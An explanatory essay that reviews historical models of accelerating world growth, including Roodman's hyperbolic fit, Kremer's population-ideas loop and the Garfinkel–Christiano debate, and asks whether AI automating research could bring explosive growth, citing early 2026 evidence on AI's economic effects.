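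Roodman fitted the model to 36 estimates of gross world product between 10,000 BC and 2019. He found B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which is far above 0. When he simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In the fitted model, the chance of never reaching infinite output from the 2019 level was 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable. The median year for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

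Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that something the model leaves out must start to matter, such as the limited flow of energy from the Sun. In one simulation he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes. Output began to explode, the resources collapsed, and output fell to almost nothing. He concludes that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable, and could speed up enormously or break down.

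Roodman also tested the model by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier data and checking where the next observation fell in the range of its predictions. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, so nineteenth-century growth was faster than even an accelerating trend had implied. The four observations since 1990 were all low. He concludes that the industrial revolution probably did break with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

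The best reason to distrust the 2047 date is that recent growth has fallen short of the curve. With B = 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, the smooth version of the curve gives growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Between 2019 and 2025 the curve rises by about 55%. At the 2000–2019 pace, output would have risen by 24%, and those six years included the pandemic recession. On the curve, explosive growth, meaning 30% a year or more, begins around 2041.

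The model can miss by this much because, in its equation, expected growth depends only on the level of output. Thirty years of slow growth affect next year's expected rate only by leaving output lower than it would have been. If the same curve starts in 2019 with growth of 3% a year, the year in which output becomes infinite moves from 2047 to about 2080. This adjustment is crude, and it still assumes that acceleration will resume immediately.

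The choice of data moves the date as well.

| Data Roodman used | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 2019 (his preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with uncertain early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with uncertain early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| One million BC to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| One million BC to 2019, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
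| 10,000 BC to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BC to 2000, De Long's figures | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures hardly change the median predicted year, at least when they all err in the same direction, but adding nineteen years of modern data changes it a great deal. With data up to 2000 the median was 2031, 31 years away, and with data up to 2019 it was 2047, 28 years away, so the date receded almost as fast as time passed. Using De Long's figures gave a year that is already in the past.

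### Did growth speed up before the industrial revolution?

Roodman's statistical tests reject the idea that output has grown at one constant rate throughout history, but few people believe that. The more serious alternative to hyperbolic growth is a single large rise in the growth rate around the industrial revolution. Ruling that out requires evidence that growth accelerated in the preceding millennia.

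Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little evidence for it. He found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

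A plausible error in one early population figure can turn an apparent acceleration in growth into a slowdown. Kremer puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth averages about 0.04% a year before year 1 and 0.06% after it. If the true population in year 1 was 255 million, 1.5 times Kremer's figure, growth before year 1 is still about 0.04% a year, but growth after it falls to about 0.03%. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin that the HYDE database gives for year 1.

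Garfinkel also ran a regression on Kremer's population figures up to 1700. The confidence interval for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both 0, meaning plain exponential growth, and values such as 0.3, for which the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Even if the figures were reliable, they would not show which kind of growth occurred.

Garfinkel also considered archaeological estimates of past population, which researchers base on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, since more people leave more behind. These estimates often show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which researchers typically link to the start of intensive farming in the region. This pattern fits a step change better than a smooth acceleration. But Garfinkel gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are uninformative on this question. In the discussion below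 his post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the data can track population at all when people are changing how they live and what they make. He also suspects that researchers may date the start of intensive farming by the burst of growth that it supposedly explains.

Roodman objects that Garfinkel tested too narrow a hypothesis. A growth rate proportional to size means B = 1, and refuting that does not refute a B of 0.55, which also implies growth to infinity. He is right about the wording, and it matters for anyone who reads Garfinkel as having ruled out acceleration in general. But the early data are still too weak to show acceleration, since Garfinkel's interval also includes 0, which would mean a constant growth rate.

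Christiano accepts that the population figures between year 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use. He thinks this removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, and that the case for it was stronger to begin with. A history made of three exponentials has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's equation, so it ought to fit better, and a good fit is weaker evidence for it. The idea of exactly two revolutions also comes from the kind of informal history that Garfinkel distrusts elsewhere. After 1500, when the data are best, growth rose over a long period, which three clean exponentials fit badly.

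Garfinkel replies that a transition spread over several centuries would look the same. The figures for 1500 to 1800 are still largely guesses, and maize and potatoes from the Americas probably gave population a boost that will not recur. His own argument starts from how different farming societies were from later ones. They drew nearly all their energy from plants and muscle, most people in them could not read, and organised research played almost no part in growth.

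Christiano uses this list to argue against Garfinkel. If many separate things drive growth, they should change at different times and the total should rise smoothly, unless something makes them change together. Garfinkel answers with an account by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which one change sets off the next. Expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run. The resulting growth then funded more invention. Such chains are plausible, though Garfinkel admits none is fully satisfying.

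The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give simplicity and how much to give historians' accounts. Garfinkel considers the two views at least comparably plausible, which seems fair given how poor the early record is.

### From past acceleration to AI takeoff

Christiano has also used past growth to argue about how suddenly AI would transform the economy, a change that people who debate AI call the takeoff. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would involve growth of 19% a year, the rate at which output doubles in four years.

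On a hyperbolic curve, the takeoff is always slow in this sense. With B = 0.55, a doubling that takes 4 years is followed by doublings of about 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9 years, so people would live through several rapid doublings before the first that takes less than a year. A step to a much faster growth mode could in principle be more abrupt.

In the exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano also considers the possibility that growth can seem to jump when a small, fast-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to affect the total. He imagines an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds around 5 percentage points a year to world growth, and a year or two later around 10. People would notice this well before the sector took over. The whole economy cannot double faster than its fastest-growing part, so a doubling within a year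 would require the automated sector itself to speed up. Christiano adds that the old and new parts of the economy depend on each other, which smooths the change further.

The argument concerns the shape of an acceleration and doesn't predict when one will happen. It also assumes that AI spreads through the economy as it improves. If a system made large advances inside one laboratory before anyone sold its work, those advances would not show up in world output before then, however smooth the earlier record was.

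Christiano suggests that the wait for the next acceleration has tended to be a small multiple of the current doubling time, and that after decades of slowing growth, stagnation has become more likely than this rule alone would imply. His answer, based on the long-run data, to whether growth will take off soon is "maybe, maybe not". He considers this uncertainty enough reason to reject the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and to look at the technology itself.

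## Whether AI could make growth accelerate again

A curve fitted to the past doesn't explain why a bigger economy would grow faster. One explanation is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. If that is why growth sped up in the past, AI could speed it up again by doing work that only people could do before.

### Kremer's loop

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this explanation into a model with three steps. He starts by assuming that each person has a small chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. This gives

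growth rate of technology = g × population

where g is research productivity per person.

The next step comes from Malthus. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Output is A × population^α, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1. Population settles at the number of people the economy can feed with that technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology lets the economy feed 3% more people.

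Population therefore grows at a fixed multiple of technology's growth rate, which is itself proportional to population:

growth rate of population = g × population ÷ (1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, which von Foerster's group fitted to population data in 1960. Total output accelerates along with population because income per person stays constant.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates for 37 periods from one million BC to 1990, and found that population grew faster when there were more people. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until year 1, and 0.073% from year 1 to 1600. Three other published series gave the same result. He argued that if scholars had filled gaps in the record by assuming constant growth, they would have hidden an acceleration rather than created one. But a few separate jumps in growth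 would also produce a positive relation between population and its growth rate over a million years, and Garfinkel's regression on the data up to 1700 could not distinguish acceleration from constant growth.

His other test compares places. Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted, and rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If people are the source of technology, the larger land masses, which could feed more people, should have had more advanced technology by 1500. The technological ranking did match the order of their size exactly. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and farming, and Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, while the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died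 out thousands of years earlier. The probability of getting this order by chance is 1 in 120.

Kremer also chose the model's parameters to match the Old World's population density and calculated what the others should have been.

| Land mass | Area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
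| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The figure for the Americas is more than six times too low, though the other two are close. There are only five cases, and size brings other advantages. A larger land mass probably has more plants and animals worth domesticating, for example, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. I still put more weight on this test than on the long series, because the ranking of technologies doesn't depend on guesses about the population in 5000 BC.

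### Why the acceleration stopped

The simple model predicts that population growth should have kept rising, but it has fallen since the late 1960s. Kremer explains this with a more realistic version in which population takes time to respond to income. Once technology improves faster than people can multiply, income per person rises, and at high incomes people choose to have fewer children. Kremer wrote after the slowdown had begun, so explaining it is weaker evidence for the model than predicting it would have been.

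This demographic transition came earlier in the richest countries, where most research took place. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates it there to about 1880. After that, extra output no longer led to extra people. It still paid for more machines, but machines such as looms and lorries couldn't invent anything, so the feedback loop from output to people to new ideas was broken.

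Growth per person in those countries then held at around 2% a year. The explanation Davidson favours is that the number of researchers kept rising while ideas became harder to find. In a version of the research equation that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones,

growth rate of technology = g × researchers ÷ A^(1 − φ)

If φ is 1, this matches Kremer's original assumption. If φ is lower, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. If φ is −1, for example, each doubling of technology means the next 1% improvement takes four times as much research. Technology then improves by a steady 2% a year if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. If their number stops growing, technology's growth rate slowly falls toward zero. Because population growth is slowing, Davidson also considers long-run stagnation highly plausible.

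Roodman is less satisfied with this account of steady growth. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. A rising share of people working in research can make up the difference for a while, but that share can't rise forever. He finds it hard to rule out that steady growth is a temporary phase.

### Machines in place of people

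Karnofsky's essay "The Duplicator" describes a hypothetical technology that can copy human minds. With it, more output could again fund more researchers, without the twenty-year wait for children to grow up. AI that did the researchers' work would have the same effect. Karnofsky calls such a system PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.

Davidson explains the economics through returns to scale. With a fixed stock of ideas, twice as many workers and machines produce about twice as much, since one could build a second copy of every factory. If ideas improve as well, output more than doubles. Growth accelerates when extra output can be used to increase all these inputs. Since the demographic transition, extra output has led to more machines and research but not more people, and adding machines alone brings diminishing returns. With AI that could replace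 workers, investment could increase labour too.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that machines do all the work, the stock of machines is worth three years of output, a quarter of output goes into building more, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 3.3% a year. If better technology lets each machine produce twice as much, growth rises to 11.7%, and slightly more than a fourfold improvement brings it to 30%. In such an economy, better technology raises the growth rate itself, so growth keeps accelerating for as long as technology improves.

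In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky says his best guess is still that past growth fits an accelerating pattern, but he is far from confident. If better data ruled that out, his case would be somewhat weaker. The theoretical argument would remain, because it doesn't use Bronze Age population figures. Most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth once machines can do all the work of research and production. And if growth rose in separate steps, as Hanson thinks, another step is possible.

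Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He wrote the report partly to check the forecasts of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would make world output grow by 20–30% a year by 2050, and about an 80% chance by 2100. Economists have been far more cautious. In the survey he cites, their average forecast for growth per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert thought there was a 90% chance that this growth would stay below 5%. But the organisers had shown them growth only for 1900 to 2000 and had not mentioned advanced AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could replace workers.

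Growth can still explode when new ideas get harder to find, as long as the loop is closed. Kremer considers the case where φ is 0, so that each invention adds a constant amount to technology rather than a constant percentage. The population growth rate is then proportional to population raised to the power of two-thirds, which still takes the curve to infinity in finite time. Roodman reaches a similar conclusion for output. The growing difficulty of finding ideas slows the acceleration, but prevents it only if the difficulty rises fast enough to outweigh everything else.

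Physical inputs are a more immediate problem, because AI needs chips, power stations and buildings. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the rush to build data centres has already pushed up the price of memory chips. Shortages like this delay growth until factories catch up. But nobody can build more land or raw materials, so these bring back diminishing returns. Land was fixed in Kremer's model too, yet growth accelerated because ideas improved fast enough. To stop growth accelerating well before it nears physical limits, fixed resources would have to matter more than land did in his model, or ideas would have to come more slowly.

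### Weak links

Even if machines become extremely good at most tasks, the remaining ones could limit total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another (the elasticity of substitution between them is well below 1). Every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts.

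If the elasticity of substitution is one-half and some share of the economy becomes unlimited and free while the amount of everything else stays the same, output is divided by the share that remains. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. Making half the economy free would double output, and making 90% of it free would raise output tenfold.

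A tenfold rise is still enormous, and the annual growth rate depends on how long it takes. Over fifty years, growth would average 4.7% a year. Over ten years, it would average 26%, which is nearly explosive even without a feedback loop. Once the rise was complete, growth would depend on the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. They had no direct record of which tasks firms automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950. The gain came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

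They then simulate the future in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the private business sector's historical pattern of automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. The outcome depends on how quickly the last weak links disappear. These numbers come from a preliminary draft and may change.

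*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to these bottlenecks. Economists also differ among themselves in their forecasts for the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points.

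Research has weak links as well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. But people had posed that problem and knew what an answer would look like, so Jones's point about choosing what to work on still holds.

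The law can also keep a weak link in place. If every prescription needs a doctor's signature, patients still have to wait for a doctor even if a machine can diagnose them perfectly. Countries with looser rules would have an advantage, since an economy growing by 30% a year becomes about 14 times as large in a decade. That might push other countries to loosen their rules too, but growth models can't predict whether they would.

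### What 150 years of steady growth can tell us

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. On a logarithmic chart the line is almost straight, apart from the Great Depression. Davidson notes that growth in England and western Europe was less regular. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during this period, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate. If ideas keep getting harder to find, inventions like these were needed just to keep the rate from falling.

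That is a good reason not to expect growth to accelerate just because AI is "the new electricity". Jones and Tonetti's accounting strengthens the point. If automation produced most of the productivity growth behind the steady trend, more automation at the usual pace would just continue that trend. For growth to accelerate, AI has to automate work faster than earlier machines did, or do work they could not.

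Machines have never replaced researchers, so the historical record doesn't show what would happen if they did. Earlier inventions made researchers more productive, but the number of researchers still depended on the size of the population and how many people chose that work. In the equation for research, with φ at −1, a one-time tenfold increase in research effort would raise the growth rate of technology tenfold at first. Growth would then return to its old rate, leaving technology about three times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. To keep growth rising, the extra output would have to fund still more AI research. As long as nobody has built this feedback loop, we should see steady growth since 1870 whether or not it is possible.

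### The figures so far

The AI boom has not yet changed the growth rate much. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect was small mainly because most of the money went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP (Furman assumes that imports made up three-quarters of the extra spending). Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the total to about 0.6%, which an economy growing by 30% a year would add in about eight days.

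These figures measure spending on AI but not its effect on productivity. Furman thinks a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agree that the effect is small so far, and say that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly began before generative AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported a more optimistic view, that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that firms were starting to benefit from earlier investment.

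Even if the optimists are right about the cause, the change is within the normal range. EIG, an American policy research group, calculates that a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year would make GDP per person 7% higher after a decade. That gain would be substantial, but productivity also boomed between 1995 and 2004.

The start of a research loop would show up in national figures later than almost anywhere else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a more direct view. The company estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). That figure is for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to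 the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

The rise is very fast, but the estimate has two weaknesses. Anthropic drew up a list of tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate and grade them, so Claude was judging how much Claude had done. The estimate also gives a share of tasks, which doesn't show how much faster research became. If the 26% took no time and the other tasks took as long as before, the weak-links arithmetic with an elasticity of one-half would give about 35% more research output. That would be a large gain for one company, but on its own it would be a one-time increase.

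Outsiders have also found the speed-up hard to measure. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had extensive access to the company's evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.
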